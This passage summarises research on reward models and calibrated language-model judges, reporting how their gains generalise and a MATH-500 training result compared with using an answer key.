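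Measured gains extend somewhat beyond the data that developers collected. Even in the bad case that Le and colleagues found, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 had about half the advantage over guessing that it would have had if trained on the older dataset itself, and the average loss was much smaller. However, all of those datasets contain fairly ordinary chatbot requests.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) has the most encouraging result. It uses a language model as a judge that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and calibrates the judge with about 100 labels. The judge stayed calibrated on responses from the model being trained, even though the labels didn't cover those responses. Training on the judge's scores raised a small model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.65 points, about as much as training with the answer key.

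The judge did less well on 1,758 training problems that the original model mostly fails. Its scores still improved the model there, but a hundred labels were not enough to match the improvement from the answer key. A reward has the most to add on these problems because correct answers are rare.
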